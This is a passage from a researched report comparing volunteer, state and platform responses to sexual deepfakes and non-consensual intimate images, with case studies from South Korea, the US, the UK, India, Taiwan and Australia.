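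The map also did not show a pupil whether she was in an image, where the image was or who had made it, and an unmarked school was not necessarily safe. Many girls responded by deleting every photo of themselves. But the map and the lists made it hard to dismiss the abuse as a few isolated pranks. That autumn the police began a seven-month crackdown, and parliament made it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes.

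Some volunteers spent those weeks trying to draw international attention. A student with the pseudonym Ji-young told KrASIA that she and others stayed up until three or four in the morning translating news and guides for victims into English. On the Chinese social network Weibo, users shared South Korean women's appeals nearly 150,000 times in two days. KrASIA says the government took the matter seriously only after it became international news. The timing is consistent with this, but the domestic press and street protests were also putting pressure on the government at the same time.

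### The government asks for tips

On 18 September 2026 the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family and the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission opened an online call, running until 31 December, for the public to report illegal sites. According to Insight's *정부, 불법촬영물 유통 사이트 뿌리 뽑는다* (2026), the call covers sites with secretly filmed footage, sexual deepfakes or child abuse material, as well as pages that point visitors to the new address of a blocked site. The public can also submit policy ideas on a separate page. The ministry plans to use the tips to get material deleted, have sites blocked and refer cases to the police.

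The national centre had already collected the addresses of 34,628 illegal sites in eight years of helping victims, and 6,683 of the sites still worked when officials checked, according to 서 (2026), in *정부, '불법사이트 특별수사팀' 신설*. But the list goes out of date quickly. 홍 (2026), in *한달에 300개꼴 생겨나는 불법사이트…도메인 바꾸며 생명 연장*, puts the number of new illegal sites at about 300 a month, so roughly 1,000 would appear while the call was open. People who come across a new address can report it before the centre's staff find it, and asking strangers for website addresses is much safer than asking them for suspects' names.

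The ministry also asks tipsters what kind of footage a site mainly carries and how it operates. Tipsters can often tell from the headings, but a conscientious one might open a video to check. Viewing secretly filmed footage has been a crime since 2020, and viewing sexual deepfakes since 2024.

### Swift's fans and the investigation of MrDeepFakes

In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The Verge reported that one post drew more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours. Large numbers of fans reported the accounts that shared the fakes. They also flooded the site with ordinary pictures of her under the slogan "Protect Taylor Swift", so that people searching for the fakes would find those instead. X suspended accounts and blocked searches for her name for about two days.

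It is hard to say how much Swift's fans achieved, because only X knows whether their reports or the bad press prompted it to act. They buried the images in search results, which a single victim can't do, but one post stayed up for most of a day even though Swift had one of the largest fan bases in the world. P11, the American whose 10 to 15 friends reported a fake Instagram account every day, got it disabled for three days.

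Unlike the fans, who targeted posts, the people who investigated MrDeepFakes targeted its owner. The site opened in 2018, hosted sexual deepfakes and ran a forum where users could pay for custom ones. It had about 12 million monthly users in late 2023. In March 2024 Sidenty, a company that investigates using publicly available data, identified the man behind the site. A Dutch newspaper contacted him for an article soon afterwards. The Canadian broadcaster CBC, the investigative group Bellingcat and two Danish outlets, Politiken and TjekDet, then investigated jointly. The site shut down on 4 May 2025, and three days later the outlets named its key figure as a Canadian hospital pharmacist.

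The site closed after journalists reported on it, but according to its notice, the cause was a service provider's withdrawal. The provider may have withdrawn because of the reporting or for another reason. This matters to anyone deciding where to apply pressure, because one supplier's decision took down the whole site at once, whereas victims had been reporting it page by page.

Most of the investigators were professionals supported by editors and lawyers. They pursued a single target who had run a business for years and left traces. The anonymous members of a school chat room leave fewer traces, and their victims can seldom get four newsrooms to investigate.

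### Costs and risks to volunteers

The work repeatedly exposes volunteers to abuse. Won read the ringleader's messages for nearly two years. A Truthdig reporter who entered Telegram rooms undercover with activists found men asking for a teenage girl's video and wondering whether she had killed herself yet. Ji-young drank large cups of coffee to stay awake, for fear of missing a victim's report. There are no good measurements of how the work affects volunteers' health, and volunteers have no employer to limit their hours or provide counselling.

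Getting into a chat room can require harming someone. The rooms that Truthdig describes required applicants to submit a photo of a woman they knew, her age, occupation and neighbourhood, and an invented sexual story about her. An investigator who submitted a real woman's photo would be supplying material for the abuse. Won kept the ringleader's interest by offering underwear instead of anyone's image, but this depended on that man's preferences.

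Retaliation is common. Hostile users published personal details of a reporter who covered the Nth Room, and Gong (2024) reported in *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* that journalists were among the targets of deepfakes by September 2024. Ji-young used a voice changer for her interview because men were trying to identify women who posted about the case. She also said that Queens Archive, a large feminist account on Twitter, had gone down after male users reported it en masse for exposing the chat rooms. Swift's fans used the same technique, which favours whichever side can organise more people when a platform acts on the number of reports.

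The 2024 law creates another risk for volunteers, because saving an image as proof counts as possessing it, which carries a penalty of up to three years in prison. Prosecutors have an obvious reason not to charge volunteers, but volunteers have to trust that they won't. Saving images of children carries an even greater legal risk.

Naming a suspect also carries legal risk. In South Korea, a true statement can be criminal defamation unless it serves the public interest, so even a volunteer who names the right person may need a legal defence.

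Volunteer investigators can do serious harm by accusing the wrong person. In 2020, amid anger over the Nth Room case, a South Korean website called Digital Prison published the names, photos and phone numbers of people it accused of sex crimes. Police found that it had wrongly accused a university professor. A student whose details it had published denied the accusation and was found dead that September. A court later sent the site's operator to prison.

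Team Flame and the victims at Seoul National University took their suspicions to the police or the courts, which could test them. Deepfakemap marked institutions rather than individuals, but a dot based on an anonymous tip could still cast suspicion on every boy in a small school. KrASIA calls Deepfakemap a "map of offenders" in one place and a chart of affected schools in another.

### Solidarity, and the reply that it lets institutions off

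Activists give two reasons for doing this work. One is that victims would otherwise have to do it alone. Ruma had moved abroad and was trying to forget the images until she met two other graduates for lunch and learned that they had received them too. Together they could compare evidence, support each other when they were not believed, and keep appealing. After the arrests she told NZCity that she no longer had to suspect every man in her department, a relief that even a good removal service would not have given her.

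The other reason is political. "If we don't apply pressure on the government quickly, they won't act at all," Ji-young said. Much of the history supports her view. DSO's evidence set off the international operation against Soranet, and six protests in 2018 drew more than 300,000 participants in total. New Lines Magazine's *The Gendered Battle Over Digital Sexual Abuse in South Korea* credits that movement with winning South Korea's state-funded support for victims, including paid deletion staff, while American and British groups still depend on donations and volunteers. On this view, victims get institutions to take over the work by first doing it unpaid.

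Critics reply that competent volunteers make it easier for institutions to do nothing, since the police can wait for a suspect if a journalist is willing to spend two years in a chat room finding one. Park Ji-hyun, the other member of Team Flame, who later became interim leader of the Democratic Party, told Truthdig that the abuse keeps recurring mainly because lawmakers, judges and officials neglect it as a problem that concerns only women.

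I find no case in this record where volunteers' efforts caused an institution to withdraw. The police had suspended the inquiries at Seoul National University before Won became involved, and the commission's blocks on Soranet had failed before DSO's campaign.

In the three years after the Nth Room case, provincial police agencies added only ten dedicated digital sex crime investigators nationwide, according to Truthdig. Won told CNN that the networks shrink during large police investigations and grow again once the authorities ease off. Volunteers have been good at prompting those investigations but have no way to sustain them.

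## The view that the state should search and delete

A public office can work on a case for years, long after volunteers would have run out of time or money. People who want the state to take over searching and deleting often point to South Korea, which opened a national centre for this work on 30 April 2018. The service is free to anyone whose sexual images have spread, or who fears that they will. *Placing Survivors First* (Hwang, Han and Kim, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the centre works. Hwang, Han and Kim wrote it for the United Nations Development Programme with help from the institute that runs the centre, so it is a better guide to procedure than to results.

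### The argument for a public service

Before the centre existed, many South Korean victims paid for deletion themselves. After it opened, survivors still had to gather their own evidence and keep checking the internet for new copies, which left them immersed in the abuse, the campaign group Human Rights Watch found in *My Life is Not Your Porn* (2021). The report drew on interviews with 12 survivors and a survey of more than 500 people. It urged the government to fund image removal, legal help and psychological support for every victim.

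A paid specialist can do this work with less distress than the person in the picture, and probably do it better. P5, the American whose pictures spread to many sites, had to learn a new procedure for each site. A specialist who sends requests every day learns each procedure once and reuses it for thousands of people. A public service, unlike the "digital undertakers", also has no reason to want images to return.

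The centre's official status also helps. In 2024 the centre backed 73,863 requests with official verification that the material was illegal, and it obtained 10,302 deletions through international partners. A victim acting alone would have struggled to learn whom to ask about one adult site that was beyond the centre's reach. Staff found that the site's address had been registered by a company in Canada, and they asked the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, to help. The company cooperated, and about 17,000 images came down.

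Kim Mi-soon, who heads the centre, told the news agency AFP that South Korea moved early because digital sex crimes became common there sooner and because women "spoke out against them just as quickly and vigorously" (The Straits Times, *South Korea's women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn*, 2026). In the same article, Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who studies image-based sexual abuse, said Seoul was "leading the way on providing holistic support services" and investing in technology to reduce the harm. She called its approach an example for the rest of the world.

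The article also quotes a 33-year-old member of the military whose deepfakes circulated in 2024 on encrypted apps that the centre's specialists could not reach. She was grateful anyway, partly because the centre helped pay for a trauma diagnosis that she could use in court. "Navigating the whole legal procedure alone while suffering trauma would have been impossible," she said. Her experience is good evidence for the support that McGlynn praised, but it is little evidence about deletion.

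### How the centre handles a case

A victim can apply by phone, through the centre's website or through 1366, the national women's emergency hotline. The police can also refer cases. A relative, lawyer or counsellor may apply on the victim's behalf, which spares the victim some of the exposure.

A counsellor asks what happened and explains which documents to send through the website. According to 김 and 안, someone who suspects an image is circulating but has no web address for it can ask the centre to look for it. Fear that images might spread was the most common problem recorded in 2025, at 27.7% of the total.

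If staff find copies, they save evidence and write to the sites; otherwise, they keep watching. The centre has direct contacts at Google, Facebook, Instagram and the Korean companies Naver, Daum and Kakao, and it has agreed a bulk deletion procedure with Microsoft's search engine, Bing. When a site ignores a request, staff can write to the company that hosts it, file a copyright complaint, or ask the standards commission to step in. The commission takes reports around the clock. It asks the site to delete the image and, if the site does nothing, puts the case to a subcommittee. For sites on foreign servers, it can tell South Korean internet providers to block access, which hides the page from people in South Korea but leaves it online everywhere else.

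After a deletion, staff check whether anyone has uploaded the image again, and they resend any request that has not worked. This monitoring lasts at least three years. The centre sends victims interim, annual and final reports, so they can find out what happened without searching.

The centre helps victims organise evidence for the police. It does not counsel people face to face, but refers them to other services, including 17 regional centres, for counselling, medical care and legal advice. Hwang and colleagues describe a woman who found sexual deepfakes of herself circulating as Telegram stickers. Staff traced the outside website where someone had made and shared them, and wrote to its administrator and hosting company. The standards commission held an emergency review, and the media regulator ordered providers to block the material. A regional centre near the woman's workplace arranged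 counselling, a doctor and a lawyer, and the case went to the police and prosecutors.

A victim who uses the centre hands over most of the searching, reporting, following up and monitoring. The victim still usually has to discover that the image exists and do much of the work of finding clues about who made it. The exception is child sexual abuse material, which the centre looks for and asks to have deleted without waiting for anyone to apply.

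### The search software

The centre developed its deletion software in 2019 and 2020, and in 2021 it added a program that automatically collects the addresses of harmful sites. The software matches images by comparing colours, movement and scene patterns instead of the file itself, a method staff call DNA technology. It can recognise a copy that someone has resized, edited or watermarked, but it would probably miss a second fake made from the same photo.

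Since April 2026 the centre has also run an AI system that looks for the sexual exploitation of children and teenagers. 김 (2026) reports in *지웠더니 또 나왔다…올해 디지털성범죄 피해 지원 30만건 넘어섰다* that the system uses about 220 keywords to collect suspicious posts day and night from 14 online channels, including X and Telegram. The AI analyses the words and images in each post, and a member of staff reviews the result before requesting deletion. The centre wants to cover 139 platforms by 2027. It is also developing a way to recognise grooming from the context of a conversation, according to *Inside AI-powered fight against digital sex crimes* (Jung, 2026).

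According to the published figures, the average number of cases each worker handled per day rose from 20.8 in 2025 to 202.1 with the new system. The centre processed 96,210 cases between April and September 2026, compared with 45,438 in all of 2025. If those daily averages apply to those totals, the 2025 cases took about 2,180 days of staff time (45,438 ÷ 20.8) and the 2026 cases took about 480 (96,210 ÷ 202.1).

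A worker who handles 202 cases in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. That may be enough for obvious material, but neither 김 nor Jung gives an error rate. The system is designed to find the exploitation of minors, so adults benefit only if it frees staff to work on their cases.

The totals do not yet show that happening. The centre supported 276,192 deletions in the first nine months of 2026, or about 180,000 without the 96,210. The equivalent figure for 2025 is about 272,600, or roughly 204,000 for nine months. If the centre counted both years the same way, its other deletion work has shrunk. There may have been less of it to do, or staff may have moved to reviewing the AI's finds.

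Seoul's city government runs its own AI system that searches for illegal sexual images around the clock and works to remove them. Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* links the system to a breakdown at the standards commission in 2024, when more than 12,000 illegal images were waiting for removal.

### People, money and deletions

The centre's workload grew faster than its staff until 2024, and its budget has since risen sharply. The table combines figures from Hwang and colleagues, later figures from Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes*, and earlier counts of synthetic images from Lee's *Half of deepfake victims are minors* (2025).

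| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People helped | 8,983 | 10,305 | 10,637 |
| Deletion support cases | 245,416 | 300,237 | 318,020 |
| Synthetic or edited image cases | 423 | 1,384 | 1,616 |
| Staff | 39 | 39 | 41 |
| Budget (million won) | 2,593 | 3,475 | 4,359 |

The 2025 staff and budget figures are from August of that year. Cases of synthetic or edited images more than tripled in 2024, the year of the Telegram scandal, and rose another 16.8% in 2025. The 1,616 victims in 2025 were about 15% of the people the centre helped that year. Of these victims, 1,474 (91.2%) were in their teens or twenties, and 1,581 were women or girls.

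The centre's staff supported a deletion in about 318,000 cases in 2025. The Straits Times article says the centre "pulled down" that many videos and photos, but Jung reports that 28.5% of takedown requests went unfulfilled that year. If that rate applies to the whole total, about 227,000 requests succeeded (318,020 × 0.715). Overseas sites account for much of the difficulty in getting material removed.

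Dividing the budget by the number of people helped gives a rough price for the service:

- 2024: 3,475,000,000 won ÷ 10,305 people ≈ 337,000 won each
- 2025: 4,359,000,000 won ÷ 10,637 people ≈ 410,000 won each

The 2024 figure is about 250 US dollars, which would pay for around 34 hours of work at that year's South Korean minimum wage of 9,860 won an hour. That is less than half the 80 hours that the hypothetical victim with 40 copies would spend in a year. The comparison slightly understates the cost of professional help, because the centre's budget leaves out the regional centres, the standards commission and the police. The figure also covers a wide range of needs, from one phone call to years of monitoring. Even so, professional help appears to cost much less than the time victims would otherwise spend, valued at the minimum wage.

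In 2025 the number of new victims fell by 10.3%, but the number from earlier years who were still receiving help rose by 26.3%. By September 2026 continuing cases made up 44.5% of the 9,712 people the centre had helped that year. A service that promises at least three years of monitoring will therefore get busier for some time even if the abuse stops growing.

### The law since 2024

In autumn 2024 South Korea's National Assembly raised the maximum sentence for making sexual deepfakes from five years in prison to seven, and banned possessing or viewing them. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker meant to distribute them. Advertising sexual deepfakes is also a crime, as is using them to threaten or coerce somebody.

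Police could already work undercover in digital sex crimes against children, and the government's 2024 measures extended this to cases with adult victims. An officer could now do the undercover work that Won Eun-ji did in the Seoul National University case, with a salary, legal authority and a supervisor.

뉴스토마토's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026) reports on a six-month crackdown on online sexual violence that began in November 2025. Police arrested 1,506 people and held 87 of them in custody. Teenagers made up 47% of the suspects and people in their twenties 31%, so the suspects are often as young as the victims.

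Parliament also strengthened the state's duty to delete. The centre began as a government project and gained a legal basis in 2021, but only as one function of its parent institute. A 2024 amendment to the victim-support law requires the state to establish a dedicated national centre, which took its present form in 2025. The law covers AI-generated images and the victim's personal details, such as a name or phone number posted beside a picture. Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes, Government Also Supports Deletion of Victims' Personal Information* (2025) describes the extension to personal details as part of the ministry's 2025 plan.

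Under the same law, the offender must pay for deletion, and the state may pay first and claim the money back. That is fair in principle, but it depends on finding the offender. The centre could not identify the perpetrator in 3,088 cases in 2025.

However, the Supreme Court recently held that combining a child's face with an adult's body does not produce child sexual exploitation material. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cyber investigation team at the Seoul police, described the decision at an Amnesty International forum in Seoul in August 2026, as reported in Pressian's *디지털 성범죄 대응, 차단 넘어 피해자 회복에 초점 맞춰야* (2026). Making child sexual exploitation material carries seven years to life in prison, while making a sexual deepfake carries at most seven years or a fine of 50 million won. The decision could also affect whether the centre deletes these combined images without a request, because it does so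 for child abuse material but normally needs a request for anything else.

### Too few staff, and the strain on them

The centre had 67 workers in 2020, 50 of them on temporary contracts. A year later it had 39, and the number did not change until 2025. There were about 74 victims per worker in 2020 (4,973 ÷ 67) and about 264 in 2024 (10,305 ÷ 39). Lee made the same complaint in April 2025, when deletion requests had grown more than tenfold since 2018 and the centre had gained two posts in a year.

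The government can reply that the jobs have become more secure. By November 2026 the centre had 47 workers, 43 of them permanent, compared with 17 permanent staff in 2020. The minister, Won Min-kyung, also presents technology as essential to a fast response, and the ministry will continue upgrading the AI system through 2027. Relying on technology is reasonable for repetitive searching, but less so for work that requires judgement, such as telling illegal images from lawful ones. Hwang and colleagues say people will always have to do that work. They add that heavy caseloads leave staff little time to write down what they have learned, so the centre probably loses some of that knowledge when a worker leaves.

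Staff also suffer from what they see. Asia Business Daily's *A Night-and-Day Battle Against Digital Sexual Crimes* describes Sung Hye Park, head of the deletion team, getting out of bed at 2 a.m. to deal with an emergency request. She had deleted 18,760 items in a year. The centre offers counselling, group sessions and workshops on burnout, but these help less because confidentiality rules prevent workers from discussing cases in detail. Software that sorts images first could reduce the number each person has to view, or it could leave staff viewing the worst ones at a faster rate.

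Other public services for victims have similar problems. Seoul Shinmun reported that in June 2026 staff at a separate network of centres for sexually exploited children and teenagers began a joint protest. They wanted at least five counsellors in each centre and permanent legal status instead of short-term project funding. A state service outlasts a volunteer group only if the government keeps funding it.

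### Deleting after the harm

One objection is that deletion begins after someone has made the image, and usually after other people have seen it. Officials accept this. Won told the business newspaper 이데일리 in September 2026 that finding and deleting illegal footage one item at a time has limits, and that the government now has to disable the sites. A government official made a similar argument in a June column for Seoul Shinmun, promising to cut off the distribution networks and their profits and to pursue servers abroad.

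The state has begun to do some of this. The centre's evidence helped the police and American investigators shut down 18 illegal adult sites and arrest their operators. 이데일리's *실제 인물 사진으로 성적 딥페이크까지…AI 음란물 생성 사이트 64건 차단* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the standards commission ordered access blocks in 64 cases involving sites that generate pornography or sexual deepfakes with AI. These blocks at least come before the harm for people whose photos nobody has yet uploaded. But new illegal sites keep appearing, and blocking sites doesn't stop people from using software on their own computers.

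The state's work can also stop when appointments lapse, which cannot happen to a group of volunteers. 박 (2026), in *올해 상반기에만 디지털성범죄 3만 3869건 삭제·접속차단*, reports that the standards commission ordered the deletion or blocking of 33,869 items in the first half of 2026, including 16,179 sexual deepfakes. But its members have to approve each decision, and when their terms expired, the commission had no functioning panel for ten months. Kim Byung-jun, who leads its team for preventing the spread of such material, told the Amnesty forum that 69,000 items went unprocessed. He described hearing victims' pain and being unable to act. The national centre could still write to platforms during the gap, but it had lost its main way of dealing with sites that refuse.

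Centralising the work also creates a privacy risk. The centre collects intimate images, names and accounts of abuse from more than 10,000 people a year, and its software has to analyse some of that material. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge the ethical problem but do not describe specific safeguards. The exposure of requests sent to Google, including some from support organisations, suggests that victims have good reason to ask about safeguards.

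### Too little help with recovery

Kim Yeo-jin leads the Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center, the support group that protested over the Google leak. At the Amnesty forum she argued that for ten years the government has measured its success by how much it deletes. She said victims feel a wide gap between those figures and their own cases, in which images remain online or nobody has identified the offender. She told AFP that without more gender equality in society and at school, "no amount of removal efforts will be enough".

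The centre's own figures partly support her. Of the 304,009 services it provided in the first nine months of 2026, 276,192 were deletion support, 25,592 were counselling, 2,164 were referrals to investigators or lawyers and 61 were medical referrals. Sending another deletion request takes much less time than a counselling session, so these counts exaggerate how much of the centre's work is deletion. Victims may also get medical help through a regional centre without appearing in these figures. But 61 medical referrals among 9,712 people is very few for a form of abuse that researchers link to depression and post-traumatic stress.

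Officials answer that the regional centres exist to help victims recover and can offer care close to home, and Won describes faster deletion as a way to help victims return to ordinary life. At the forum, Heo Min-suk, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, proposed a better test, in which the government would measure when victims' suffering ended and how quickly they resumed their lives, as well as how fast images came down. No published figure does that yet, so it is hard to know how much the extra deletions help the people in the pictures.

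Some victims do not qualify because the law defines what the centre may delete. Hwang and colleagues note that abuse consisting only of text may fall outside that definition. Footage of a live streamer who says someone forced the broadcast may also fall outside it, because officials tend to presume the streamer took part willingly unless a police report shows coercion.

### Britain, Taiwan and Australia

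The Revenge Porn Helpline in Britain does similar work on a smaller scale. SWGfL, the charity that operates StopNCII, runs it for adults. According to SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Handles Record Number of Cases in 2025*, the helpline received nearly 25,000 reports that year and reported more than 20,800 images for removal, with a removal rate above 94%. The South Korean centre's rate is much lower, at 71.5%, but the two organisations may count differently, and the centre sends about 15 times as many requests, many of them to illegal sites whose operators have no interest in cooperating.

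British children have their own service, which can have an image removed if it is illegal, according to the IWF's *Report Remove* page. In the first half of 2026, however, 152 of the reports in which a child believed some imagery was fake fell below the legal threshold.

Taiwan also has a government centre, but it leaves more for the victim to do. The centre handled 6,966 consultations and 2,478 formal complaints in 2025, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare. In nearly half of the consultations, staff told people about StopNCII, which is little use to someone without a copy of the deepfake.

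Australia gives the job to a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which takes complaints from victims free of charge and can order a platform, a hosting company or the person who posted an intimate image to remove it within 24 hours. This power covers altered images. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man to pay a penalty of A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of several prominent Australian women, the first major case of its kind under the country's Online Safety Act. South Korea's national centre can ask for a deletion but needs the standards commission or the media regulator to compel one.

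## The view that platforms should remove images on request

When an agency asks a platform to remove an image on a victim's behalf, the platform still decides whether to do so. Many campaigners and governments want the law to penalize platforms that don't delete an image by a fixed deadline after one request from the victim or someone acting for them. The United States, the United Kingdom and India all now have such a deadline in force.

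### The case for a deadline

In the UK government's *Tech firms will have to take down abusive images within 48 hours*, published in February 2026, Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, said that "no woman should have to chase platform after platform." Alex Davies-Jones, the minister for violence against women and girls, said in the same announcement that responsibility belonged with the firms that had the power and resources to act. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) began enforcing the American law, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that AI had made everyone a possible target and that the law gave families a way to fight back.

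The practical argument is that only the platform can delete the post, and it can do so without a court order or a known suspect. A removal deadline would therefore work just as well in the many South Korean cases where nobody has identified the perpetrator.

There is also some evidence that platforms respond to legal pressure, though it comes from one audit of one platform. In the audit, X removed images reported for copyright infringement but not those reported as non-consensual nudity. A platform that ignores a copyright notice can be liable for damages, and no comparable US federal rule then applied to intimate images. Backers of a removal deadline want intimate images to be treated in much the same way as copyrighted ones.

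### The American law

The Take It Down Act passed the House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is real or fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and three if they are a child. Section 3 of U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers removal and gave platforms a year to prepare.

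The removal rules apply to any website, app or online service that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for user posts, including messages, videos, images, games and audio. They also apply to any site that regularly hosts intimate images without consent as part of its business, so they cover a dedicated deepfake site even if its owner bans uploads and chooses all the content. Congress left out broadband providers, email, and services such as a newspaper's website, where the publisher selects the content and comments are a side feature.

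In *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) read the test as applying to each service separately, so a company whose main business is something else may still have one service that qualifies. They add that nobody yet knows how broadly the FTC will interpret "service". The definition does not mention search engines. Google's parent company, Alphabet, received a reminder letter from the FTC, but Alphabet also owns YouTube, which is clearly a forum for users' videos, so the letter does not show whether search engines are covered.

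A valid request has to be in writing and contain four things:

- a physical or electronic signature from the person shown, or from someone authorised to act for them
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant details
- contact information

The Act does not require proof of identity. After receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

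Congress limited the term "digital forgery" to images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from real ones. A crude deepfake may therefore fall outside the definition, though it can be just as humiliating for the person it shows. Section 3 uses the broader phrase "intimate visual depiction", so a victim could argue that realism matters only for the crime. The FTC's guide for businesses describes digitally created or altered images without mentioning realism.

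The guide also goes beyond the statute in ways that match what the American interviewees wanted. The FTC tells platforms to consider letting people send a request directly from the photo or video, and to make the process easy for people without an account. It also says a platform should give each request an identifying number and tell the person whether it removed the image and, if not, why. These are recommendations, but a platform that ignores them will find it harder to show that it complied.

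### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit, Discord and X, to remind them of their duties. On 19 May the FTC opened a website where people can complain about a platform that has ignored a valid request or has no process for making one. Its name is almost the same as that of Take It Down, a hash-matching service for children's images run by an American charity, but the FTC's site does not remove anything.

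The FTC says it sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudify tools the day after the deadline. In its template for those letters, the FTC (2026) told each company that staff had found no way for people to request removal, asked for a reply within 48 hours, and said the letter was not a formal finding that the company had broken the law. A request form on such a site will help few victims, because it is useful only when the image appears there and the victim knows which tool the maker used.

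Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088. In June the law firm Orrick, in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), listed the enforcement so far as the two rounds of letters, the complaints website and the arrest of two people under the Act, announced by federal prosecutors in New York. Determining whether platforms now meet the deadline requires testing their responses.

The FTC relies on victims to report platforms that fail to remove images. Military Consumer, its site for service members and their families, asks them to help hold platforms accountable. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which explains what to do if 48 hours pass without a removal or a reply. Victims can now complain to a more powerful body instead of writing to the platform again, but they still have to track the hours and file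 the complaint.

### What the Act changes for the victim

The Act reduces the work in three of the eight tasks. Searching gets easier because a victim who reports one copy does not have to report identical copies on the same platform. Following up gets easier because a platform's silence after 48 hours is now a possible violation. Watching for re-uploads changes least, because the duty covers only copies the platform knows of when it handles the request, and the FTC only encourages platforms to use hashing to stop the image from coming back.

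The victim still has to learn that the image exists, find it on every other platform, save evidence, send each request and deal with the police. Section 3 does not require platforms to keep a record of who posted the image, so a victim who reports it before taking a screenshot may now lose the proof within two days. The Act does let an authorised friend, lawyer or charity send the request for the victim.

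In the example of the victim with 40 copies, suppose the copies are identical and spread evenly across ten platforms. The victim sends ten requests instead of 40, so the first round of work falls from 20 hours to 5. But if one copy reappears on each platform every month, the victim has to send ten new requests each time, which takes 5 hours. The total for the year is 5 + (12 × 5) = 65 hours, compared with 80 before. Most of the work was repeat work, which the Act doesn't reduce unless platforms choose to do more than it requires.

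The word "identical" could reduce the saving further. A cropped or watermarked copy is not identical in the ordinary sense, and Orrick notes that nobody knows yet what counts as "reasonable efforts" to find copies. The firm advises platforms to consider perceptual hashing, which can recognise altered copies, and to ask victims for web addresses, post numbers and account names. These details would help staff find the image but make the form longer.

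### Deadlines in Britain and India

Britain's 48-hour deadline began as an amendment by Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer who has campaigned on the issue. Hanson (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, writes that the government announced the rule in February and then, in response to her amendment, promised to add its own version to a crime bill. The bill became law on 29 April as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and its section on intimate images came into force on 29 June.

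According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the person reporting an image must declare that it is an intimate image shared without consent, and that they are the person shown or act for that person. They must also give their contact details and enough information to identify the content. These requirements are close to the American ones. The British duty goes further because platforms must also remove content that is "the same, or substantially the same", which should include a cropped copy. Search engines have a matching duty to keep the image out of their results.

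Until then, British platforms had to take illegal content down "swiftly" once they knew of it, as Ofcom, the online safety regulator, explains in *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*. The new law replaced "swiftly" with a limit of 48 hours, but it is less strict about single images than the American law, which requires platforms to remove the image. British platforms must run proportionate systems designed to remove it within the limit, so one missed deadline may not be a breach if the system as a whole is sound.

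The maximum penalties in Britain and America differ greatly. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is $1 billion, which equals the maximum American penalties for about 18,800 violations. The British law also made it an offence to defy an Ofcom decision on intimate images without a reasonable excuse. *Online Safety* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes this as personal criminal liability. In September Ofcom (2026) said it would consult by the end of the year on adding the 48-hour duty to its codes of practice, which tell companies how to comply.

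Kendall had promised that a woman would "report once" and be protected everywhere. The duty Parliament passed applies only to the platform that receives the report, so a victim with images on six services still has to contact six companies. Keeping the promise depends on platforms sharing hashes of the images, which falls under separate duties to search for images without being asked.

India has the shortest limit of the three. Amended rules that took effect on 20 February 2026 cut the time for removing nudity, sexual content and morphed images from 24 hours to two, according to *IT Act & Rules*, a Q&A from India's information technology ministry (MeitY). Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* lists sexual deepfakes among the complaints that the two-hour limit covers.

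| | United States | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit after a request | 48 hours | 48 hours | 2 hours |
| In force since | 19 May 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 20 February 2026 |
| Search engines | Not mentioned | Included | Included |
| What a platform risks | Up to $53,088 per violation | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue, or blocking | Losing its legal protection for users' posts |

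Victims have reason to care whether the deadline is two hours or two days. X left a Taylor Swift deepfake up for about 17 hours. Under the American rule, it could have stayed up for another 31 hours, even if someone had requested its removal the moment it appeared. Hanna Basha, a lawyer who represented the television personality Georgia Harrison in a case about intimate images, asked "Why 48 hours and not 24 or even 12?", according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*.

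A two-hour limit may expire while a small company's staff are asleep. Even a large company will struggle to have a person look carefully at each disputed complaint, so software will make more of the decisions. The same Indian amendments also cut the time for obeying a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* describes those orders as covering unlawful content in general, so the change also helps a government that wants critics' posts deleted quickly.

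### False requests and wrongful removal

Digital rights groups object that people will use the request system to remove lawful images. According to The Machine Herald's *FTC Begins Enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act One Year After Enactment* (2026), Becca Branum, director of the Free Expression Project at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington policy group, warned that the American law encourages platforms to remove too much and compared it with the copyright system. People have long used copyright notices to silence critics and competitors.

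The copyright system has two safeguards that Section 3 lacks. Someone whose post is removed can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the post unless the complainant goes to court. A complainant who knowingly lies can also owe damages.

The removal rules also cover more images than the crime in the same Act does. Publishing an image of an adult is a crime only if, among other conditions, the image is not a matter of public concern and the person did not voluntarily expose what it shows in a public or commercial setting. The removal rules have neither of these conditions. A politician who appears naked in a newsworthy photograph could ask for its removal, although posting it would not be a crime. A hostile stranger could also pose as an adult performer and sign a request to remove images the performer sells.

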